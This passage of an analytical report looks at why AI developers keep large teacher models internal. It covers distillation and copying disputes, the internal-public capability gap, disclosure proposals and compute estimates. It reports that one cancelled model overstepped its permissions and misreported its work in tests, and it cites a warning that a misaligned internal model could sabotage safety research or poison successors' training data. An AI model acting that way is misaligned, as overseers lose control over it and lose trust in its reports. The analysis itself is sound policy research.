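| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | Public, then withdrawn from the API | A cheaper model did about as well, and OpenAI wanted to prioritise future models | Weak: one ambiguous answer about GPT-4.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Never released | None | Weak: an unsourced claim about the October version, which Amodei probably denied |
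| Google | Gemini 3.5 Pro | Gemini 3.5 and 3.6 Flash | Cancelled | None | Weak for this model, though Google says larger models teach Flash |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 5 | Restricted to vetted partners | Mainly its cybersecurity capabilities | Moderate: unreleased models wrote some of Opus 5's training data, but Anthropic doesn't name them |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Cancelled | It overstepped its permissions and misreported its work in tests | Very weak: timing and similar scores |

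### Cost, capacity, quality and safety

Serving cost and scarce computing capacity are both reasons to offer smaller models, but charging more solves only the cost problem. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and earns $6 an hour serving a large model or $9 serving a small one. The large model is profitable, but a company with too few GPUs would still drop it for the small one. Of the six cases, only GPT-4.5 is explained mainly by these two reasons, and OpenAI cited both when it withdrew the model. Limited capacity probably also contributed to the restriction on Mythos Preview.

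Disappointing quality is the best explanation for Behemoth and Gemini 3.5 Pro, and a possible one for Claude 3.5 Opus. In all three cases the explanation comes from anonymous sources, which is unsurprising because companies rarely announce that an expensive model turned out badly. Claude 3.5 Opus is the hardest to classify because Bloomberg's source and SemiAnalysis disagreed about how good it was. If SemiAnalysis is right, serving cost is the better explanation.

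Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it thought attackers could misuse the model, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not trust the model to follow instructions. Both companies stated these safety reasons themselves and gave up sales as a result.

In the three cases from 2024 and 2025, the reasons were cost, capacity and quality, while in two of the three from 2026 the reason was safety. Six cases are too few to establish a trend, and safety is a more flattering reason to give than poor quality. But models that can break into well-protected systems did not exist in 2024, so developers now have a safety reason for holding models back that they lacked then.

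### What copying is worth to a rival

A fifth possible reason is protection from copying. Rivals can train on the answers of any model they can query, and a developer can prevent this by keeping the model internal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists this lack of access among the limits on what developers with little compute can gain by distilling the leaders' models.

Epoch estimates that distilling a stronger company's model can cut a developer's compute needs several-fold, though it calls its evidence patchy and doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. Distillation takes little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.8, those amounts would cost $100,000 and $2.5 million, excluding input tokens.

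Developers who sell access to a model have little legal protection against distillation. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, explains that US copyright requires a human author, so a model's answers are not protected. Trade secret law may protect a model's weights, but its answers are harder to protect because any customer can obtain them. One US appeals court found it improper to collect public insurance quotes on a huge scale with a bot. A court could extend that reasoning to distillation, though Tiwari notes that it would not fit perfectly. Contracts offer the best protection, because the leading developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, but they do not bind a company that obtains the answers from someone else.

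### How OpenAI guards its models' reasoning

Developers can also sell a model's answers while hiding how it reached them. OpenAI explained this approach in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. Its models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Customers see only a summary of these steps because the full reasoning can contain information missing from the final answer, which makes it especially valuable for training another model.

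OpenAI mainly cites safety. A student model can acquire its teacher's skill in hacking or biology without the safeguards that limit its use, so the student may help with attacks that the teacher would refuse to assist. Even harmless coding answers could teach skills useful for attacks. Developers also have a commercial interest. A person familiar with US officials' findings told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

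To test how much the hidden reasoning matters, OpenAI trained two students from the same pretrained model in programming and defensive security, one on a teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what a customer can see. The student with the exact reasoning generally did better at first. After further training, it kept its lead only when it could use the largest amount of compute tested for its answers, and with less compute the other student did better, according to Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skill, but the mixed result suggests that the limit is modest and that a rival can learn a great deal from the visible answers alone.

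OpenAI says it has made its models' reasoning much harder to obtain. Automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and outside attackers may find approaches that its automated ones didn't try. The company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the pace rose significantly over the summer.

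### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with its models to Moonshot and said the company had used fraudulent accounts. The same month OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work.

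The dispute grew after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that on 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and spoke of finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios, the White House science adviser, cited government information in accusing Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Neither man published the underlying evidence with his statement.

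China's embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded" (Business Today, *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*), and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed the country's AI progress to self-reliance (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). Moonshot had already answered rumours of copying on 21 July, when Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). According to the same report, Dean Ball of OpenAI, though hostile to K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

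Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside the company also pointed to the lack of evidence. Hancock cited the short time since Fable 5's release. This is a good argument against Fable being the main source of K3's abilities, but a weaker one against it having contributed at all, since a few billion tokens can improve a model late in its training.

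The US government widened the accusation in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and called distillation the core of their strategy. This is a stronger claim than Epoch's estimate that distillation narrows the gap with the leaders without closing it, and that developers still need to do much of the training themselves.

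OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. It linked a core of the activity to people connected with Moonshot but could not determine whether all the operators belonged to one group, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026). The campaign began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, a week after Moonshot announced K3. Most of the activity therefore came too late to shape the model as first announced, though it could have helped with an update or a successor.

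None of the accusers objects to distillation itself. Anthropic acknowledged in February that AI developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Anthropic's statement about the industry makes it more likely that some Claude models were distilled from larger ones, but it doesn't identify any of them.

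### Whether fear of copying keeps models internal

The developer did not give copying as its reason in any of the six cases, and the companies' later actions suggest that it was not a major one. Anthropic released Opus 5 two days after Kratsios's accusation and Fable 5.1 in September. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra the same month. Both companies improved their defences against copying while they went on selling. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that technology could help solve the problem (Semafor, *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026). But Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

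Keeping a teacher internal also gives limited protection if the developer sells a good student, because a rival can distil the student and indirectly gain some of the teacher's abilities. If GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to GPT-6 Astra on coding, withdrawing Astra would not stop a rival from training a model that codes nearly as well. Withholding the teacher mainly protects abilities that the student lacks, such as the hacking skill that separates Mythos 5 from Opus 5. A rival's copy of a model with that skill would take sales from the developer and would also be dangerous, with fewer safeguards.

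Fear of copying could become a stronger reason to hold models back. If hidden reasoning turned out to be easy to recover or not worth hiding, a developer with a long lead might keep its best model for its own research and sell only weaker ones. That would make sense only if the extra months of advantage were worth more than the lost revenue, and no developer has published such a calculation.

### Why open-weight developers publish the teacher

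DeepSeek published R1 together with its students, so outsiders can measure how much capability each student lost, which they can't do with Maverick and Behemoth. Epoch compares R1 with four of the students on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
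| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B model distilled from R1 keeps most of R1's score on MATH but scores 22 points lower on GPQA. A customer who could buy only the smaller model would hardly notice the difference on ordinary mathematics, but would on difficult science.

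Moonshot published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than Behemoth. Only 16 of its 896 experts are active at a time, however.

The incentives differ partly because the companies earn money in different ways. American developers rely largely on paid access, so giving away their best model would reduce their sales. Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips and investment, and turned to open models partly for that reason, according to Antena 3 CNN's Romanian account of a CNN report. Many organisations also prefer models they can run on their own machines, where they control their sensitive data. A company behind the leaders probably has less to lose from publishing its models, because few customers would pay a premium for a closed model that isn't the best.

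Publishing a model's weights also eases the developer's shortage of GPUs. Within 48 hours of launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because demand was approaching the limit of its computing capacity. A developer that keeps its weights private can only ration access or raise prices in that position. Once Moonshot's weights are available, other companies can serve the model on their own machines, although Moonshot then loses some of the revenue.

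An open-weight developer may even want others to train on its models' outputs. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that Thinking Machines began post-training its Inkling model with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude forbid equivalent use. Sequoia also reports that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier. It wants American developers to sell controlled training rights, which would probably benefit the start-ups it invests in. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Olmo models he helped build at the research institute Ai2 learned from both open and closed models.

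These incentives can change quickly. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after R1 appeared, Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, and Meta has moved from publishing its best models to selling access to them. Chinese authorities have also discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, according to a Reuters report that Sequoia cites. A company that overtakes its rivals has more to lose by publishing its weights, so a successful open-weight developer may stop releasing them.

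### Whether very large models can make money

The 2026 releases suggest that developers can sell giant models at a profit, although GPT-4.5's short life had encouraged the opposite view. Anthropic sold Fable 5 for $50 per million output tokens, OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6 Astra, and both companies then released successors at $40. They did this while selling cheaper models that scored nearly as well on many tests, and while GPUs were scarce enough for Anthropic to ration Fable 5. If they had been losing money on every answer, they would have had good reason to withdraw the models, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5.

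This is only indirect evidence of profit. Neither company publishes the sizes or margins of these models, and both charge much less than the $150 that OpenAI asked for GPT-4.5, so the new models may be smaller. A developer might also accept a loss on its flagship to attract customers to its other models. Even a healthy margin on each answer may not cover the cost of building the model, since research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, according to Epoch. Still, the strong claim that very large models are too expensive to sell at all no longer fits what developers do.

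Agent work is probably the most important change. GPT-4.5 mostly answered questions, and better wording was rarely worth 15 times the price. An agent completes a task that would otherwise take a person hours. On the research test Terminal-Bench Science, GPT-6 Astra cost $18.33 more per task than GPT-6.1 Sol. If a completed task is worth $200 to the customer, Astra is the better purchase when it raises the chance of success by more than about 9 percentage points. For a task worth $20, the increase would have to be more than 90 points.

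Customers are willing to pay for Fable and Astra because reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked, gives these larger models skills that customers value highly. Steep discounts on stored text also reduce the bill for agent work, which is the work that justifies using a large model.

Better hardware has reduced the speed problem. By NVIDIA's specifications, a GPU in its newer GB300 systems reads about 8 trillion bytes a second, while the earlier estimate for Behemoth assumed 3 trillion. About 25 of these GPUs, instead of 67, could therefore generate 100 tokens a second for one user. Newer GPUs cost more per hour, so the cost per token falls by less than the speed rises.

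Free services remain the exception, because a company can't pass the higher cost on to users who pay nothing. Google, for example, gives free users Hydrogen rather than Argon.

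## The gap between internal and public capability

A developer that can sell its largest model at a profit may still use it internally for months before customers can. The size of the resulting capability gap depends on how one measures it.

### Three ways to measure it

The simplest measure of the gap is the delay between the day staff start using a model and the day the public can buy it or one as good. For Claude Mythos Preview, the delay was 15 weeks. Usually only the developer knows when staff started using a model. If the developer never releases a model, as with Behemoth, the delay has no end date until an equally good one goes on sale.

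Another measure is the difference between the internal and public models' scores on the same test on the same date. This works even for models that are never released, but someone has to test the internal model, and the result depends on the test. At launch, for example, GPT-6 Astra matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a broad index but was far better at hacking.

Another way to measure the gap is to compare what a fixed budget buys. Suppose an internal model costs $20 per attempt at a task and succeeds 70% of the time, while the public model costs $5 and succeeds 50% of the time. With $1,000, the internal model completes 35 tasks and the public one completes 100. If a program can check the answers, the public model can also make four attempts for the price of one internal attempt, and at least one will succeed 94% of the time if the attempts are independent. By this measure the public is better off. But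 a larger budget doesn't help with a task that the public model always fails.

The budget measure also reflects advantages that don't come from the model itself. Staff use a model at the cost of serving it, while customers pay a price that usually includes a margin. A developer can also use far more computation on each answer than it would sell to a customer. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who argue that this can raise a model's effective capability far beyond what its training compute suggests. A gap can therefore exist even when staff and customers use the same weights.

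### What a three-month delay is worth

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that pace, a three-month delay in public release corresponds to a gap of 3.5 points.

The gap can also be measured in task length. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times how long skilled people need for various tasks and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A researcher at a leading AI company, quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), thinks this length has doubled roughly every four months since 2024. If so, when the best public model lags the internal one by d months, the internal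 model's task length is 2^(d/4) times as long, or about 1.7 times for a three-month lag. With that lag, if the public model could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, the internal one could complete 20-hour tasks half the time.

| Delay | Points on Epoch's index | Factor in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 15 weeks (Mythos Preview) | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 7 months | 8.2 | 3.4 |
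| 12 months | 14.0 | 8.0 |

These are averages, and progress comes in jumps. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 153.1 points in November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) to 161.7 the following April (GPT-5.5 Pro), a pace of about 20 points a year. A developer that holds a model back during such a jump has a larger gap than the table suggests. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. Four months of progress at the average pace would be less than 5 points, and the jumps probably explain the difference.

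The index is also too imprecise to measure small gaps. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, so a difference of 3.5 points is within the uncertainty of a single model's score.

The result also depends on which companies' public models are counted. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it scored 4.8 points above Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic had been selling, but less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had been selling since April. Anthropic's lead over the public in general ability was therefore small, but its lead in hacking, which a broad index hardly measures, was probably much larger.

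### When distillation narrows the gap

A developer can shrink the gap without releasing its best model if a cheap student recovers most of the teacher's ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash are a useful test because Google sold both and confirmed that it distilled Flash from Pro. On Epoch's index, the May 2024 versions of Pro and Flash scored 127.2 and 122.5, and the September versions scored 132.7 and 130.4. Flash trailed Pro by 4.7 points in May and 2.3 in September, and the September Flash outscored the May Pro. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and further post-training may have closed part of the distance.

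Distilled models recover some of their teacher's abilities more easily than others. R1's distilled models came much closer to it on ordinary mathematics than on graduate-level science, so a public model can be close to its internal teacher on one test and far behind on another.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) studied how much a student can recover when the developer tries to prevent it. To defend against copying, the teacher alters its written reasoning so that it still reads well but is less useful for training. Earlier researchers had tested such defences on students that learn equally from every example, but a determined copier would concentrate on the most useful ones. Allouah and colleagues therefore gave each example a weight proportional to e^(ηv), where v measures how much the example helps the student on its target task and η sets how selective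 the student is. With η = 1, two examples with v = 1 and v = −1 receive 88% and 12% of the weight, instead of half each.

Against the strongest existing defences, selective students were about 50% more accurate than ordinary ones on two sets of mathematics problems, scoring about 60%, for example, where an ordinary student would score 40%. In a separate experiment with summaries of commercial models' reasoning, even unselective students recovered some of the teacher's ability.

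The developer's best defence reverses the student's method. It makes each answer less likely by a factor of e^(−λv), where v is how much the answer would teach the student and λ sets the strength of the defence. Allouah and colleagues propose an approximation that needs less computation, in which a small model stands in for the student while the teacher writes. On one set of problems, it took 1.6 times the teacher's usual computing time, compared with 2.9 times for the best existing defence. They still conclude that strong distillation is difficult to stop.

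These students were trained on deliberately degraded text from the teacher. A developer that distils its own model has clean text, the teacher's full probabilities and the teacher's grading, so it should recover more of the teacher's capability. But the experiments cover only mathematical reasoning, which is also what R1's students recovered best, so they provide little evidence about obscure facts, long agent tasks or hacking.

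### When distillation hides the gap

Distillation can also make the gap harder to see. If a developer releases only the student, public tests measure only the student's ability. Maverick has a score of 133.0 on Epoch's index, but Behemoth has none, so the index can't show how far apart they were.

Developers can publish scores for the models they withhold, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, but most outsiders could not repeat the tests. Anthropic used its own version of Epoch's index, which it renamed the day after publishing the system card so that readers wouldn't confuse it with the public leaderboard.

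A student's scores may also make it look closer to its teacher than it is. Open-weight models offer a rough comparison, since many learned partly from stronger models' answers. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, finds that on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, the best open models match the best closed models of 8 to 10 months earlier. It also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap considerably, although several of its "private" benchmarks were not fully private. Public benchmarks may understate the gap because developers choose training data that resembles well-known tests. If the same is true of a closed developer's student, its published scores will understate how much better the unreleased teacher is at unfamiliar work.

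### Internal models in AI research

The most serious concern is that the gap could reinforce itself. A developer uses its unreleased model to speed up research, so the next model arrives sooner. If the developer keeps that model internal too, the next round of research goes faster still. Kwon and Casper argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that internal deployment is "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it", because decisions about internal models determine which products exist later and when. They also point out that companies often fix problems in public models because those problems become visible, whereas outsiders can't see a model used only inside the company.

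Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised internal model could manipulate safety research, put exploitable flaws into code or poison its successors' training data. An unreleased teacher model is particularly well placed to poison training data because it is used to generate it.

How much such models speed up research is uncertain. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic stated in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. Anthropic also reported that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. But earlier in the year, as Charnock and colleagues note, it had reported that staff who used Mythos Preview were on average four times as productive.

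The two figures are compatible if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 12 hours, and AI makes eight of them go four times as fast. Those eight hours shrink to two, the other four stay the same, and the project takes six hours, which is twice as fast. Anthropic's overall figure would then mean that AI produced the fourfold gain on less than two-thirds of the work. The rest could include waiting for experiments to run, since 11 of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues mentioned limited compute as a constraint on automated research.

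The fourfold figure may also be too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the sample size, level of detail and framing of the questions in a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. The risk report covered models up to Opus 4.6 and not Mythos Preview, but the fourfold figure has the same weakness if it also rests on self-reports. The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide to research speed, because much code is routine.

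If Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's research 1.5 times as fast during the 15 weeks before Fable 5, the company would have gained the equivalent of 7.5 extra weeks of progress, or about 2 points on Epoch's index. At twice the speed, which Anthropic says it has not reached, the gain would have been about 4 points. This rough estimate assumes that scores rise in proportion to research speed, which they won't if compute is the bottleneck. Rivals were also using AI in their research, so the 14-point trend already includes part of the effect.

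These figures don't show a runaway process, but by August Anthropic again had a model that its customers didn't. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model, which Anthropic calls "Model 2", appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic does not plan to release it. It is unknown whether any released model was distilled from Model 2. In the same risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

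### Competition and revenue

The main reply to this concern is that competition keeps developers from holding back a good model for long. Buck Shlegeris makes this argument in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the safety research group Redwood Research. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and an early form of o1 existed by November 2023, ten months before its public release. Shlegeris thinks competition has since made developers release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them, and that OpenAI probably couldn't hold back a leading model for seven months now.

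He also estimates that working inside an AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is his guess at the value of all private information useful for AI safety, including how companies train their models to behave, so it does not measure the capability gap. He notes that outsiders can learn about a model before they can use it, as they did when Anthropic published its evaluations of Mythos Preview.

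The releases of 2026 partly support Shlegeris's argument. Fable 5 came out 15 weeks after Mythos Preview was first used internally, and OpenAI was selling a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks after cancelling it. But competition pushes companies to release models only while rivals are close. Shlegeris expects that if one company's models speed up its research enough to give it a secure lead, it will feel less pressure to release them, and the gap will grow just when outsiders most need information.

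Delays can also come from efforts to make AI safer. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 post from the group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argues that developers shouldn't delay a model's release unless they also slow its development and internal use. The post's reasoning is that a misaligned model that automates AI research will shape the goals of its successors, so a safety check just before public release comes too late. Meanwhile, a long delay leaves the public less prepared and concentrates power in the company. The post even suggests that a model able to automate AI research should be sold to the public before its developer uses it for that purpose.

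AI Futures Notes acknowledges that attackers could misuse a public model, and that rivals could use it in their own research or distil it, which would shorten the leader's advantage and speed up everyone's progress. It suspects that this acceleration is the largest drawback, but tentatively judges the benefits of release to be greater. Its case for release is weakest for models like Mythos Preview, where a few months of restricted access gave defenders time to repair software.

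Selling a distilled student only partly addresses the concerns about keeping the teacher internal. Customers get much of the teacher's everyday usefulness, and society gets some warning of what AI can do. But outside researchers who study the student may not find the teacher's most dangerous skills or its faults, and the developer still has the better model for its own research.

### What researchers expected in 2025

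In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed and spoke to 25 researchers at leading AI companies, universities and other organisations. They asked what companies would do with models that could significantly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The interviewees' reasons are listed below, with the number of interviews in which each came up.

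| Reasons to keep the models internal | Interviews | Reasons to release them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited compute | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and fear of copying | 6 | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| | | Outsiders know more about other fields | 4 |
| | | Secrets get out anyway | 3 |

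The argument about compute is similar to the budget measure of the gap. One former researcher at a leading company suggested that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If customers would pay much less than $1 million for the same compute, the company would do better to use it internally. A start-up founder replied in effect that companies have to show investors growing revenue, and that "holding a model back is expensive".

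One participant, a PhD student, predicted that companies would train a base model and not release it, because serving it would be uneconomical and rivals might copy it. Instead, "they will distill it themselves to their cheaper models that they do inference on". The prediction shows that the idea of keeping the teacher model internal was familiar to AI researchers, not that any company was doing it.

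The study has several limits. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and one person devised the categories for the answers. They used Claude to sort each participant's view as internal, public or uncertain. In their abstract, they report that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research models for internal use. The ten firm answers and six mixed ones add up to only 16, so the two counts must come from different readings of the interviews.

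Events since then have not fully supported either side. OpenAI now sells GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates High for its ability to speed up AI research, so at least one company has released a model of the kind that half the participants expected to stay internal. But Anthropic has kept Model 2 internal. Most companies will probably release some of their most capable models and keep others internal, so the size and duration of the internal models' lead matter most.

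### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can learn about this gap only if developers tell them or let them test the models. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of questions for developers to answer about the models they use internally.

| Category | Examples of what developers would reveal |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the models relate to public ones, how far they diverge in areas such as hacking, their scores on tests of AI research, and the share of internal computing they use |
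| Usage | Which tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | What monitoring is in place, how the developer has tried to defeat it, and how the models score on tests of misalignment |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how the developer responds to worrying behaviour |

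Charnock and colleagues expect companies to resist a long list of disclosures, so they prioritise four: how far internal models diverge from public ones, what safety measures apply to the internal models, which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it would respond, and how much of the training process human experts review.

This shorter list would reveal a difference in abilities but not whether distillation connects the two models, because it omits the question about how they are related. A company could report that its internal model is much better at hacking without mentioning that its main product was distilled from that model. Charnock and colleagues give good reasons to want that information. Knowing that one model was distilled from another helps outsiders judge what safety training it had, and they cite research showing that a student model can pick up its teacher's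 behavioural traits through hidden signals in the training data.

Neither list directly gives the delay between a model's first internal use and its release, which is the simplest measure of the gap. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use but gave the question lower priority. Developers could easily report the date of first use, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, and anyone could then calculate the delay from the release date.

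Under one proposal, developers would report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly, because a company that reports only when it releases a model could leave out internal work unconnected with the release. Summaries would be public, while regulators and trusted outside organisations would receive the sensitive details. Keeping those details confidential would address some of the companies' objections. News that a rival had moved much of its computing to internal research, for example, could push other companies to do the same. Some laws already require confidential reports on risks from internal use, but companies have little guidance on what to put in public ones.

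Written reports are hard to verify, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer could understate what an internal model can do and nobody outside could check. They think companies have little incentive to mislead because a false statement would leave a written record, but that record deters companies only if the truth comes out. Direct testing is stronger evidence. Earlier in 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, METR published the first assessment of internal-use risks to cover several companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their strongest internal models. With regular access, an outside body could run the same tests on internal and public models on the same date, which would measure the gap directly even when the company sells only the distilled model.

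## What unreleased teachers do to estimates of training compute

Outsiders who can't test a developer's internal models often look at training compute instead, because models trained with more compute tend to perform better. For closed models, they usually have to estimate it, starting from the models that developers release. An unreleased teacher can make those estimates too high or too low.

### Three estimation methods

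Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models and the compute used to train them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how it works out the figure when the developer doesn't give one. Its preferred method counts operations:

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six covers both the forward and the backward pass. The next method starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of GPUs × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

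Utilisation is the share of peak speed that GPUs reach in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because GPUs spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Developers rarely report it, so Epoch prefers to count operations.

If the developer has published neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the model's score and takes the median across benchmarks.

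### Behemoth both ways

Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, and Meta's training mixture had more than 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion = 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI's list of the largest known models also puts Behemoth's training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations. Epoch rates the estimate as high-precision but calls it preliminary because Behemoth was still training.

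The token count is the weak point in estimates of Behemoth's training compute. Meta's figure of 30 trillion tokens describes its "overall data mixture" rather than Behemoth specifically, and the two models it released used 22 trillion and 40 trillion. Meta's 32,000 GPUs, at 390 TFLOP/s each, did about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so each possible token count implies how long the run took.

| Tokens Behemoth processed | Training compute | Days on 32,000 GPUs |
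|---|---|---|
| 22 trillion (as for Maverick) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 35 |
| 30 trillion (Meta's mixture) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 48 |
| 40 trillion (as for Scout) | 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 64 |

Meta never said how long the run took, so the hardware can't give an independent estimate. It can only show that the operation count is plausible, since 48 days is an ordinary length for a large run. If the larger model that Zuckerberg praised in late January was Behemoth, its training began at least nine weeks before Meta announced it. But large runs stop and restart, and Meta had already begun Behemoth's post-training by the announcement, so nine weeks is compatible with every row of the table.

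The calculation also leaves out post-training, which for Behemoth included large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Scout and Maverick

Meta published the token counts and GPU-hours for the two released models on its model card, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives the same token counts but takes them from Meta's card, so it doesn't confirm them independently. The hardware estimates below assume a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s for an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic.

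| | Maverick | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Compute from parameters and tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 2.38 million | 5.0 million |
| Compute from GPU-hours at 30% to 50% utilisation | 2.5 to 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.3 to 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Utilisation that would make the two methods agree | 26% | 23% |

The methods agree to within a factor of about two, which is good for this kind of estimate. The hardware method gives the higher estimate both times, so the GPUs either ran less efficiently than usual or did work that the formula doesn't count.

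Behemoth's forward passes probably don't explain the extra work, although Meta ran some of them specially for Maverick's newly added data. Maverick used about 108 GPU-hours per billion tokens, while Scout used 125. If Maverick's total included much computation by a model 17 times as large, Maverick should have used more GPU-hours per token than Scout. Meta probably counted the teacher's passes elsewhere.

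Behemoth's pretraining run, at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have taken about 37 million GPU-hours. Meta's model card lists 7.38 million for Scout and Maverick together, which is only about a sixth of the pretraining total for the three models.

### Records that leave out the teacher

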